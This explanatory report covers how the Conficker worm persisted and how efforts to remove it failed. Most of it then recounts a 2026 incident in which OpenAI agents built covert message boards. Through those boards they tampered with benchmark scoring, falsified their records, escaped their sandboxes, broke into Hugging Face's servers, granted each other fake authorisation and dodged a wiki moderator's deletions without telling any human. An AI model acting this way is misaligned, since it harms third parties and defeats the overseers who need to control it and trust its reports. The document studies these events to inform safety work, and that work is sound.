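Conficker's operators quickly responded with a version that, from 1 April 2009, would choose from 50,000 addresses a day across the internet domains of more than 100 countries. The Working Group had less than three weeks to recruit the organisations that ran those domains, and most agreed to help. But in March the Working Group missed a few addresses, and The Rendon Group reports that nearly a million machines updated to the new version.

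Machines with the new version could also pass updates directly to one another. In April the operators used this route to install a fake antivirus product and a program for sending spam. Nearly a million people bought the fake product, for $50 to $100 each, according to Asghari and colleagues. The operators are not known to have sent any instructions after that.

The Working Group regarded keeping the operators out as its greatest success, but it is hard to know how much damage this prevented. The direct route between machines remained open, and the operators don't seem to have tried hard to use it again. Publicity, or Microsoft's $250,000 reward for information leading to their arrest, may have scared them off. The blocking probably mattered most for the older versions, which lacked the direct route and in late 2009 accounted for about six million internet addresses, compared with fewer than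 400,000 for the newer one.

A botnet is harder to cut off when its machines link directly to each other, but it can be done. In September 2026, American and European authorities disrupted Sality, a botnet of this type that had been active for 23 years. Ahmed (2026), in *Sality Botnet Linked to 11 Million IPs Disrupted After 23 Years*, reports that the authorities cut the infected machines off from the operator. The machines still need to be cleaned.

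### The infections after the last instruction

In April 2010 Mikko Hypponen of the security firm F-Secure called Conficker a "headless botnet" of millions of idle computers (Prince 2010, *Conficker*). But the worm needed no instructions to copy itself. In a typical country, infections peaked around the end of 2010, about 20 months after the operators' last known instruction. Asghari and colleagues think growth stopped because the worm ran out of vulnerable machines to infect.

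The researchers used the defenders' records from 62 countries between February 2009 and September 2014. Many internet providers change a customer's address every day, so one infected machine can look like several. To limit this error, they calculated the average number of distinct addresses seen per hour. This misses machines that are switched off, but it makes comparisons between countries fairer.

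After the peak, infections in each country fell by a roughly constant percentage. In the median country, the number left after t weeks was

N(t) = N(0) × e^(−0.009t)

This is a decline of 37 per cent a year. The slowest countries managed about 23 per cent and the fastest more than 50.

A constant percentage decline removes fewer machines each year as the population shrinks. At the median rate, five million infections would fall to 2.5 million in about 18 months, but the last one would take about 33 years to disappear. The last Argentine ant nests on Tiritiri Matangi seemed to struggle because they were small. Conficker has no such Allee effect to speed up its final decline, because a lone copy works as well as one among millions and can infect other machines without a partner.

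Nearly a million machines were still infected when the study appeared in 2015. *Venerable Conficker Worm Survives on Obsolete Legacy Systems* (Lemos, 2016) reported infection traffic from about 600,000 addresses in June 2016. The latest widely reported estimate, from 2019, was about 500,000 infected machines. If the earlier decline of 37 per cent a year had continued, about 100,000 would have remained in 2019. These counts used different methods, so they can't show exactly how much the decline slowed, but they don't suggest that Conficker was close to disappearing.

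A more recent case declined at a similar rate. *Hunting in the Dark* (2025) tracked Crackonosh, a program that secretly uses other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. After a security firm identified it, the number of addresses seen each day fell from about 90,000 in October 2022 to 26,000 in February 2025, or roughly 41 per cent a year.

### Did national clean-up campaigns help?

Several governments and internet industries set up centres to clean infected computers. Typically, a centre collected data on infections and passed it to internet providers, which directed affected customers to removal tools. Asghari and colleagues compared Conficker's decline in countries with leading programmes, such as Germany, Japan and Australia, with its decline elsewhere. They found no visible effect. Chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one they observed more than half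 the time (p = 0.54).

Only a few countries had such programmes, so the comparison could easily have missed a modest benefit. Staff at the German centre told the researchers that much of Germany's response to Conficker came before the centre opened. Internet providers may also have ignored these infections because the botnet already seemed harmless. The result is good evidence that the programmes did not greatly speed up Conficker's removal, but weaker evidence about what they could do against a more urgent threat.

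Two North American internet providers reported that some customers ignored repeated warnings and others cleaned their computers, which were soon reinfected. Finland, which had run a notification system since 2005, had consistently low infection rates, but one country's record is not enough to show that the system was the reason.

The researchers were better able to explain how many machines became infected. They divided each country's peak infections by its use of the vulnerable Windows versions, so that heavier use alone would not make a country look worse. By this measure, countries with high rates of software piracy had 5.5 times as many infections as those with low rates, all else equal. Countries with poorly developed computing and communications had 2.2 times as many as those with well-developed ones. Together, these factors accounted for 78 per cent of the variation. People with pirated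 copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates for fear of losing the software, so they also miss security fixes and clean-up tools.

Neither result explains why infections later fell faster in some countries than in others. The researchers tested whether the difference depended on how quickly people replaced Windows XP and Vista, the main vulnerable versions. Infections tended to fall faster where people replaced them faster, but the correlation was only 0.26. In many countries Conficker disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows did, so the owners of infected machines were apparently slower than average to upgrade.

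### Why the defenders could not remove it

Most infected machines contacted the Working Group's servers about once a day, so the group knew the internet addresses of millions of infected computers, but it still could not clean them. People searching for the last ants on an island, by contrast, may not know where any of them are.

The operators had used encryption to stop anyone else from sending instructions through the addresses, so defenders who took over an address still could not control the machines that contacted it. In many countries it is also illegal to change the software on someone else's computer without permission. The Working Group could keep the operators from directing the infected machines, but removing the worm depended on millions of separate decisions by owners and their internet providers. Its members regarded the clean-up as their greatest failure, though some doubted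 that complete removal had ever been realistic.

Cutting off the operators also made the clean-up seem less urgent. In February 2014, Jisc, which runs the British universities' computer network, stopped its own monitoring for Conficker, saying that the worm posed little threat and that the monitoring produced only a handful of alerts a day (Jisc, 2014). This was a reasonable use of limited staff, but infected machines were still a risk. In January 2010, nine months after the operators' last known instruction, an infection had forced Greater Manchester Police to disconnect from the national police computer for three days.

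A Conficker infection was also a sign that a machine was open to other attacks. Asghari and colleagues found that 15 per cent of the addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a newer and more dangerous botnet, also appeared in the Conficker records. The overlap was six per cent in a stricter, day-by-day comparison. Both figures are high given that each botnet had infected only a small percentage of internet users.

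Authorities have sometimes used a botnet's own command system to clean infected machines. In 2019 French police took over the servers behind Retadup, another worm, and used them to make its copies delete themselves. This cleaned 850,000 computers, according to *850 тысяч компьютеров очистили, ботнет уничтожили* (Antipov, 2026). But in November 2026 *Retadup Worm Resurfaces 7 Years After Takedown to Spread CoffeeLoader Malware* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that revived Retadup servers were distributing malicious software again. In a similar attempt, an update in late 2023 was supposed to dismantle Mozi, a botnet of internet-connected devices, but more than two years later some devices were still spreading it, although nobody maintained it.

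### A worm written to remove another worm

In August 2003, while a worm called Blaster was spreading through Windows computers, an unknown author released a second worm, Welchia, to remove it without asking the computers' owners. Welchia entered through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, tried to install Microsoft's repair and restarted the computer. It was also programmed to delete itself at the start of 2004, a safeguard that no one can build into an animal released to control pests, such as the cane toad.

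Welchia removed Blaster from some machines, but it searched for new machines so aggressively that its traffic overloaded networks. It disrupted the US Navy and Marine Corps' internal network and, for several hours, the State Department's system for checking visa applicants. Biologists test whether a control agent will attack the wrong species, but much of Welchia's damage came simply from its spread. Its author may have meant well, but each copy kept searching for machines regardless of how the traffic affected the network.

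### Where the comparison with biology fails

Conficker's developers released all five main versions of the worm, the last in April 2009. Unlike tumour cells, its copies did not accumulate small inherited changes on which natural selection could act. After the last version, the worm therefore could not develop resistance to a removal tool, however many machines people cleaned. Worms driven by AI models may not have this weakness, since a model can try different methods on different machines.

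Clean-up could still favour the infections that were hardest to reach. Careful owners cleaned or replaced their machines early, which left a growing share of the infections on neglected machines. If owners differed greatly in how careful they were, the decline should have slowed as the easier machines disappeared. Asghari and colleagues saw little sign of this up to 2014, when a constant percentage decline still fitted the data well, but such a slowdown could explain why so many infections remained in 2019.

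People can also destroy a worm's habitat with little harm to anything else. A computer with the patch and a strong password is much harder for Conficker to infect, and newer versions of Windows do not have the original flaw. Conservationists cannot replace an island's forest with one that Argentine ants cannot enter. But owners replace computers for their own reasons and at their own pace. Joe Stewart, a member of the original Working Group, told Lemos that Conficker would remain a problem until the old systems died. He said many of their owners had pirated software, had turned off updates and had no motivation to fix anything.

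## The message boards built by OpenAI's agents in 2026

Conficker's copies could pass updates to one another, but only people could write those updates. In mid-2026, AI agents at OpenAI worked out new methods by themselves and left them where other agents could find them. Nobody at OpenAI had planned this, and the company stopped it after about ten weeks.

Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. One was OpenAI's own technical report. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports on six days of work inside OpenAI. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

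### A note about a missing file

OpenAI trains and tests many of its agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. Most agents are supposed to work alone, and many have no internet access. They still need to install software, so OpenAI let them download it from Artifactory, a storage service that many sandboxes shared. Many agents used the same login for it.

On 12 May an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it could not reach, so it left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to "upload if found!" The next day, agents exploring the same store found similar notes and began to write their own, which they could do without breaking into anything. The notes grew into a message board, and by 26 May agents were using information from it to reach the internet through a flaw in Artifactory.

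A team at OpenAI noticed some of this at about the same time. On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day, security staff traced suspicious network traffic to agents using the service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. On 4 July, the agents' heavy use made Artifactory unavailable. OpenAI then took it offline, blocked the route to administrator rights and switched to a fresh installation.

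OpenAI erased the board unintentionally when it made the fresh installation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders who dealt with the outage did not know about the board or see why it mattered. OpenAI's repairs left agents with other ways to write in the store.

### The second board

Testing resumed on 7 July, when OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. In each task, an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and the benchmark's developers suspect that many tasks have no solution. Agents that could solve their tasks had less reason to look for help, and OpenAI found that the 198 unsolved tasks, 22 per cent of the benchmark, accounted for 93 per cent of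 the tasks that agents discussed on the new board.

By 17:00 on 8 July, about 20 hours after the first of these runs began, some agents were again exchanging messages through Artifactory. At 23:00 an agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841 opened the board that most of them would use, apparently without knowing about the existing one. Seven hours earlier, it had found that it could create folders in a shared part of Artifactory. After concluding that its own task was impossible, it worked out that other agents could read the folders' names, and it created a folder whose name was a request for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

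The old messages had been wiped, so they could not have prompted the new board. But about 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained while the first board existed. When the company reviewed one of the training runs, it found that serious unauthorized communication, such as sharing data with other agents, had become much more common as training went on. Training had also reinforced the behaviour, so wiping the messages did not remove it.

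Wijk and colleagues report that about 1,200 agents used the main board from 8 to 13 July and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A few of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI also offers to the public.

### How the agents divided the work

Within an hour of the board's opening, one agent suggested that anyone could compute the flags from published information, and another later confirmed it. The agents could have submitted those flags and earned a perfect score. But some had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained a flag, which OpenAI's scorer did not do. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to defeat this nonexistent safeguard and gained nothing on the benchmark. The board spread the mistake as efficiently as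 it spread discoveries, much as a well-marked trail can keep ants on the longer of two paths.

About ten hours after the board opened, an agent with the same task as PHASEONE10841 arrived with a much larger computing budget. Wijk and colleagues call it PHASEONE[big], because OpenAI redacted part of its name. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes, and PHASEONE[big] took over the research. It gave other agents hundreds of assignments, which fell into three broad projects: replacing the programs under attack with easier ones, falsifying the record of what an agent had done, and tampering with the scoring. Agents that accepted an assignment often handed parts of it to others.

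PHASEONE[big] had only the authority that other agents gave it, although its role made the group look more like a company with a manager than an ant colony. PHASEONE[big] sent about 20 per cent of all assignments on 9 July and about 5 per cent by 11 July, as other coordinators became active. The investigators traced the work of 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had at some point received a job that led back to PHASEONE[big]. The group was therefore still self-organizing, although some agents had far more influence than others.

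The agents' conventions also developed piecemeal. Agents began their folder names with "zz" so that they would appear first, because the usual tool listed folders in reverse alphabetical order. On 9 July one agent created a personal mailbox, but nobody ever posted in it. Five hours later another agent, apparently without having seen the first mailbox, made an inbox because the main list had grown too long. The idea caught on slowly, and a third agent copied it about eight hours later. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, agents started to sign important messages with cryptographic keys. At least 19 published keys that day.

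The agents coordinated through stigmergy, using folder names as ants use scent. Unlike a scent trail, which fades unless ants keep renewing it, a folder name stays until someone deletes it, so a newly started agent could pick up in minutes what others had taken days to learn. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies how groups form shared conventions, interprets the episode as coordination that required no rogue intent. The board's conventions fit that interpretation well, since each began as a fix for a small practical problem.

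The agents often coordinated poorly. They posted HOLD to ask others to wait and VETO to block a plan, but some agents ignored these messages. One agent proposed a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and then went ahead.

Some agents risked their own tasks to help the rest. Certain experiments were likely to crash the agent that ran them or ruin its task, so "recruiters" looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. One agent tried to force its virtual computer to restart and never came back. Others then posted warnings not to repeat the test. The group lost very little, because the test's result stayed on the board.

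### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents turned to Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find clues about how the scorer worked. On 10 July one of them found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet, and posted them on the board. Early the next morning the same agent found a way to read protected files on Hugging Face's servers. Until then about 20 per cent of the agents on the board had been taking part, but more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active during this period soon joined in. By 13 July agents had run their own commands on 41 of the company's servers, gained administrator control of some of its systems, and copied four private code repositories and some private data.

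Cooperation among the agents made this possible, just as peace between nests helps Argentine ants displace other species. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. They are less sure how much of the coordination helped the agents towards their goal and how much distracted them.

At about 01:30 on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all 11 that the investigators ranked as the most important coordinators of the attack. The investigators do not know why, but they suspect that some outside process killed them. Activity then fell sharply, and on 13 July Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. Many ordinary agents stopped at the same moment as the coordinators, so nobody can tell whether activity fell mainly because the group depended on its coordinators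 or because it lost so many other agents.

The group's records outlasted the agents that made them. Agents that arrived after 13 July rediscovered the board and adopted the signing method. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator rights. The group was able to persist without any agent surviving from one episode to the next because the records stayed readable and OpenAI kept starting new agents with the same habits and many of the same impossible tasks.

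That also explains why OpenAI's second intervention worked better than its first. The first, on 6 July, wiped only the messages, and agents were exchanging new ones within two days. The second removed the agents, their tasks and the place where they exchanged messages. It began after a security alert on 19 July prompted an investigation, and the next day staff connected the agents to the break-in, which Hugging Face had already made public. Staff disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, cut the sandboxes off from Artifactory and blocked ExploitGym from running. By 23 July they believed they had shut down every run of the research model's family, but on 29 July they found one more version still running.

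OpenAI could shut the agents down because it owned the computers they ran on, whereas the people who fought Conficker did not own the infected machines. The shutdown took about ten days, but more than two months had passed between the first note and the alert that led to it. The difficulty with this population was recognizing the problem. Agents that copied themselves to other people's machines would be harder to shut down.

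### What the agents wrote about the rules

Models of this kind write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Wijk and colleagues found strong evidence in these chains of thought that agents often recognized they were breaking the rules. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra" (Hugging Face's systems). Another noted that the attack was outside its intended scope, then continued: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found no agent that concluded the attack was a legitimate part of its task.

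They also searched all of their roughly 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered telling a human. They found between three and six, none of which did. Some wrote that reporting was not their task. Others wrote that they had no way to reach anyone, but did not look for one. A few raised the alarm on the message board instead, as if it were in charge.

Some agents did refuse. OpenAI quotes one that wrote, "Current board shows people gaining HF worker RCE, clearly unethical. We won't." (RCE is the ability to run commands on someone else's computer.) Another agent asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, but dropped the plan when a third agent vetoed it as social engineering. OpenAI adds that some agents took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

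Peer pressure could also work in the opposite direction. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because nobody had authorized it. Another agent, which had no authority to grant permission, then posted GO with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as permission, writing, "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!"

Refusals changed little, partly because a stolen credential posted on the board helped every agent that read the board afterwards, and an agent that quietly refused to take part left the credential there. Even if most agents had refused, the few that did not would have kept adding to a shared stock of tools. A group of this kind can therefore behave worse than its typical member, and training each agent to be somewhat more scrupulous may improve the group less than one would expect.

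The evidence about what agents wrote is weaker than the evidence about what they did. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), and Wijk and colleagues had six days, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. It made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading. They could not rule out that it had lied to them. It may well have missed a few more agents that considered raising the alarm, but it seems less likely that it missed hundreds.

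The figures for the size of the board are more secure. The investigators traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that had produced them, and six more to a particular agent. OpenAI supplied all the data and could redact the report, but the investigators write that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say so.

### A public wiki

OpenAI's agents also found a place to write on the open internet. DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers that anyone could edit, had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). On 4 September the Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, reported that AI agents had used the wiki as a message board earlier in the year. The researchers had rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's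 edit history.

The agents swapped test answers and discussed ways to get around their sandbox restrictions. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that they posted 18,000 messages over six weeks, using 3,700 names they chose for themselves. Fortune (2026) counts more than 15,000 edits and reports that roughly half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. The number of agents is uncertain because one agent may have used several names.

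According to a timeline by the programmer Simon Willison, agents began posting lists of links on 24 May, and a human moderator noticed the pages and cleaned them up on 2 June. Activity rose sharply on 16 June, with about 13,000 edits over the following week. The moderator deleted pages by hand, in alphabetical order. By 19 June the agents had noticed the order and were making backup copies with names beginning with "ZZZ", which the moderator would reach last. One agent posted instructions for the others on which backup to try if the page they were reading vanished.

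Business Today (2026) reports that the moderator removed about 100 pages a day over the next five days and spent tens of hours on the work in all. The agents were making more than 1,800 edits a day. Edits and pages are not directly comparable, but one person working in the evenings had no realistic chance of keeping up. The agents also learned from the deletions how to avoid them. Activity stopped on 22 June, and Willison presumes that OpenAI had shut the agents down. One more burst of edits, on a different topic, followed on 1 and 2 July.

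On 5 September, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards and that such incidents called for more transparency (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026). It also admitted that it had not disclosed the episode publicly, and promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour by its models. The details of the deletions and backups come from the outside researchers and the press.

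The late disclosure affects how much can be concluded from the August investigation. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to look only at 7 to 13 July, which excluded the first board and the busiest weeks on the wiki. In a letter, the Office of US Senator Blumenthal (2026) asks why OpenAI provided data from such a limited period and how it had failed to notice nearly 20,000 messages on public websites. Volunteers have since found further sites with signs of agent activity, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), though it is less clear whose agents left them. The numbers for that week in July therefore describe only the best-documented part of the activity.

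### Were the agents "rogue"?

Many journalists have called the agents rogue. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which often criticizes AI companies, and the computer scientist Cal Newport say this language is misleading and blame poor engineering instead.

OpenAI's own account gives them a good deal of support. The company let agents that were supposed to be isolated share a writable store, and gave them tasks that may have been impossible. Its staff had seen agents using a message board by late May and again in June. It had also switched off some safeguards to measure the full extent of the models' hacking ability, and it was not running its usual automatic checks on their chains of thought. OpenAI estimates that its current version of those checks would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Most of the agents were trying to pass a test,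 so "rogue" is also misleading in suggesting that they had turned against their makers.

A badly built sandbox explains how the agents could reach Hugging Face, but not why they continued after writing that nobody had authorized them to be there. OpenAI traces this partly to training, which had sometimes rewarded agents for answers they obtained by breaking into parts of their environment. One might reasonably call that an engineering failure too, but the fault lies in what the agents learned to do, and a stronger sandbox would contain the behaviour without correcting it. Calling the agents "rogue" exaggerates how far they had aims of their own, while calling the problem "poor engineering" can make it sound easier to fix than it is.

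In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra took a darker view than Khlaaf and Newport, calling the incident a major warning shot that might be the last. OpenAI also uses the phrase "warning shot". The phrase is fair, because the attack did real damage to another company's security while the agents still ran on hardware that their developer could switch off. The incident offers little evidence about whether there will be further warnings before something worse, so any answer is a guess.

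The missing safeguards are the best reason to expect such behaviour to be rarer in ordinary use. OpenAI tested how readily a model breaks into its surroundings during ExploitGym tasks, and found that this tendency can drop by a factor of more than 100 when the model runs with the instructions and software that customers get. But one agent is enough to start a message board. Suppose, for illustration, that each run independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a board. The chance that at least one of 30,000 runs does so is about 95 per cent. If safeguards make each run 100 times less likely to start one, that chance falls to about 3 per cent, but over three million runs it is again about 95 per cent. OpenAI's review of past training and testing covered millions of runs.

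## Laboratory groups of AI agents: can their shared habits be changed?

OpenAI ended its agents' message boards by shutting down the agents that used them. Researchers have tried to steer groups of agents without shutting them down, mainly in laboratory games. The agents in these games run on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, and their shared habits are as simple as which letter to use as a name. Because the games are simple, researchers can run the same group dozens of times and measure how much pressure it takes to change a habit.

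### The naming game

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, used a game from earlier experiments with people. In each round, a program picks two agents at random from a group of 24. Each agent chooses one of ten letters as a name without seeing the other's choice. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points, and if they differ, both lose 50. Before choosing again, each agent sees a record of its last five encounters. The instructions describe a game between two players and never mention a wider group, so no agent has any reason to seek group-wide agreement.

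The groups agreed anyway. At first most pairs failed to match and several letters were about equally popular, but then one letter took over. With three of the four models, this took at most about 15 population rounds, each with as many encounters as there are agents. The fourth, Meta's older Llama 2, was slower. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement.

The researchers then cut the list to two letters, Q and M. Agents running on Llama 3.1 had no clear preference at the start, choosing M in 50.8 per cent of 10,000 first moves, but all 40 groups settled on M.

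The preference appeared only once agents had a history. After one encounter, agents nearly always kept their letter if they had matched and switched if they had failed, which favoured neither letter. At the third choice, agents that had played M and then Q, and failed both times, went back to M 85 per cent of the time. Agents that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. This lifted M to 56 per cent of third choices. M then produced more of the successful matches, so more agents kept it. Each agent had the bias all along, in how it responded to certain histories, but a test of agents without a history could not reveal it.

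The bias was weaker in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its groups split 26 to 14 between the letters, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8 per cent of the time.

### How many agents does it take to overturn a convention?

To test how firmly a convention holds, Ashery and colleagues started groups in full agreement, with only one letter in every agent's memory. They then introduced committed agents, which always used the other letter. If there were too few committed agents, the group settled into a mixture of the two letters, but above a threshold everyone switched to the new one.

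| Model | Group size | Committed agents needed to overturn the favoured letter | Committed agents needed to overturn the other letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The zero means that Llama 3.1 groups dropped Q without any outside pressure. In a similar experiment with people, the threshold was 25 per cent. The figures for AI agents are rough because each comes from ten trials, or three for Llama 3, but the differences between models are very large.

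An invented rule shows how such differences can arise. Suppose that an agent adopts the new letter whenever at least three of its last five partners used it. If 10 per cent of the group is committed, few ordinary agents meet that condition, and use of the new letter stalls at about 11 per cent. If 20 per cent is committed, enough ordinary agents switch to persuade others, and soon the whole group uses the new letter. The threshold is about 17 per cent. It falls to about 3 per cent if two partners in five are enough to persuade an agent, and rises to about 40 per cent if it takes four.

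A fairly small difference in how readily each agent changes its choice can therefore make a very large difference to the group. The three Llama models were also harder to switch away from one letter than the other, while Claude showed no such difference. Llama agents that had agreed on the favoured letter tended to return to it after a few failures, while those that had agreed on the other letter were quicker to try a different one.

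### Small groups settle by luck

Chance has more influence on small groups than on large ones. In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, Tanaka (2026) had agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o name an object "Dog" or "Cat", with no reward for agreeing. The winning name varied from run to run in groups of eight, while "Cat" won consistently in groups of 800. Tanaka calls this effect of chance "memetic drift", after genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene variant is. Genetic drift is also strongest in small populations.

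In Tanaka's model, an agent hears one word at a time and shifts its own leaning a little towards it. Let N be the number of agents, h a slight tilt in favour of one word, and α the size of the shift after each message. The probability that the favoured word wins is then roughly

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Nh/α))

Suppose the tilt raises the odds of the favoured word by 1 per cent each time an agent speaks (h = 0.01), and α is 0.5. The favoured word then wins 54 per cent of the time in a group of eight, 88 per cent in a group of 100, and almost always in a group of 800. Tanaka concludes that agreement among agents is not by itself evidence that they reasoned their way to an answer. A small group may have agreed by luck, and a large one may have amplified a bias too weak to notice in any single agent.

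Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found the same pattern in the naming game, using pairs of words from a test of social stereotypes. They recorded how four models respond to every possible history and used the records to simulate groups too large to run directly. As groups grew, one word of each pair came to win every time, except in a few cases where large groups never agreed. This took two agents for some pairs and about 10,000 for others. The winner was not always the word individual agents preferred. Llama agents on their own leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay".

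*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) points out that whether such a habit counts as a norm can depend on the size of the group, because a large enough group starting from the same conditions never reaches the alternative. Size also affects how easily the habit can be changed. A small group whose memories are erased has a fair chance of settling on something else, but a large group that restarts with the same model and instructions will probably return to its old habit, much as OpenAI's agents built a second message board after the company wiped the first.

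### Which alternative, and which agents?

The size of the minority needed to change a convention also depends on which alternative it proposes. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (*Indirect tipping*, 2026) calculated the threshold for every possible switch among eight words for emotions. In groups running on a DeepSeek model, committed agents making up 3 per cent of the group could switch it from one particular word to another, but switching it back took more than 63 per cent. The group abandoned another word for an alternative without any committed agents, and no number of committed agents could reverse that change. Testing a convention against one alternative therefore gives little indication of how robust it is against another.

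A committed minority can therefore sometimes move a group from word A to word C and then to word B when the group will not move directly from A to B. Fewer than one in ten routes through a single intermediate word needed fewer committed agents in total than the direct route. When three words were available and the committed agents stopped too early, the third word took over in 3 to 13 per cent of cases. *Indirect tipping* suggests that defenders could use these routes to move a group away from a harmful habit, but the group might end up with one that nobody chose.

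In all these experiments, any agent could meet any other. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, instead placed 10,000 simulated agents in a network where a few, called hubs, had many more contacts than the rest. The median threshold was 3 per cent when the committed agents occupied the hubs, 16 per cent when they were scattered at random and 35 per cent when they had the fewest contacts. For most of the models, conventions were also easier to overturn in networks than in fully mixed groups, so tests on mixed groups can overstate how stable a convention is. But Llama's favoured words were harder to overturn in a network.

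The same hubs are useful to people who want to correct a group. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) proposes measuring how agents respond to their neighbours and using the results to decide which agents to audit or give new instructions first. On uneven networks, those agents are the hubs. An operator who can change the hubs' instructions could steer the group with little effort, but so could an intruder who gained control of them.

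### Does the change last?

A group may keep a new habit after the agents that imposed it have left. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested this with nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions. A program repeatedly picked one agent, showed it what every other agent currently supported, and asked it to choose a side. The agents had no memory of earlier turns. For nearly every model and pair, the probability of choosing the first opinion fitted one curve:

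P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

Here m is the first opinion's lead among the agents, from −1 when all of them oppose it to 1 when all support it. The constant β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures the model's own bias towards the first opinion.

Suppose that β is 2 and every agent currently opposes the opinion that the model prefers. With a leaning of 0.1, an agent switches to the preferred opinion only about 3 per cent of the time. The few that switch soon conform again, so the majority holds. With a leaning of 0.5, an agent switches 12 per cent of the time. Each switch weakens the majority and makes further switches more likely, so the group returns to the preferred opinion. For this value of β, the group returns only if the leaning is above about 0.27.

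Groups of 50 agents running on Google's Gemma 3 kept an imposed opinion in one case and dropped it in another. The researchers added 35 stubborn agents to change a group's opinion on whether to classify people by gender self-identification or by biological sex, and the group kept the new opinion after those agents were removed. This resembles a lake that stays cloudy after the pollution has stopped. When the choice was between renewable and non-renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents changed the group's opinion only while they were present. The researchers estimate that a Gemma group could get stuck with an imposed opinion on more than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs, compared with about 30 per cent for a group running on an OpenAI model.

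De Marzo and colleagues call a trapped group "misaligned", but they mean only that it holds the opposite of the opinion it would have chosen if it had started evenly split. One of the choices they tested was between cats and dogs. The instructions also gave the agents almost nothing but other agents' opinions to base their choice on, which encourages conformity. The results held up when the researchers reworded the instructions, but agents with evidence to consider might be harder to trap.

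Changing agents' rewards is another way to steer them. Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, had 20 agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 choose repeatedly among 16 positions, numbered from 0 to 15. One reward was highest at position 12, but Qian wanted the agents at position 0 and offered a separate bonus only there. Whenever the bonus exceeded the highest reward, all 20 agents went to position 0 in all eight runs. When the bonus was smaller, most groups gathered at or near position 12. Qian concludes that an intervention either switches such a group completely or does nothing.

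One would expect this of agents that can see how each position is rewarded and pick the one with the highest reward, so it may not apply where incentives are less explicit. Qian also found that cutting the reward rate by 0.5 moved every group to position 0, while raising the bonus by 0.5 had no effect. But the cut lowered the highest reward from 8.4 to 2.4, while the bonus rose only from 6 to 6.5. In another condition, a bonus of 18 worked without any cut.

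These thresholds should not be applied directly to agents doing real work. In the naming game, agents are rewarded for matching and instructed to study their history, and the letters they choose have no consequences for anyone. All the ordinary agents in a group run on the same model, usually one from 2024 or 2025, and they cannot recognize or exclude a committed agent. The broader finding that the threshold varies with the model, the alternative offered and the agents' positions is more likely to apply to real work, because it recurs across several models and sets of words.

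### Conflict without a harmful instruction

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous behaviour in AI models, has studied groups doing more realistic work. In one experiment from *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three copies of the same Claude model worked on an ordinary programming job on the same machine. Each had to rewrite the same piece of software in a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. The team ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model.

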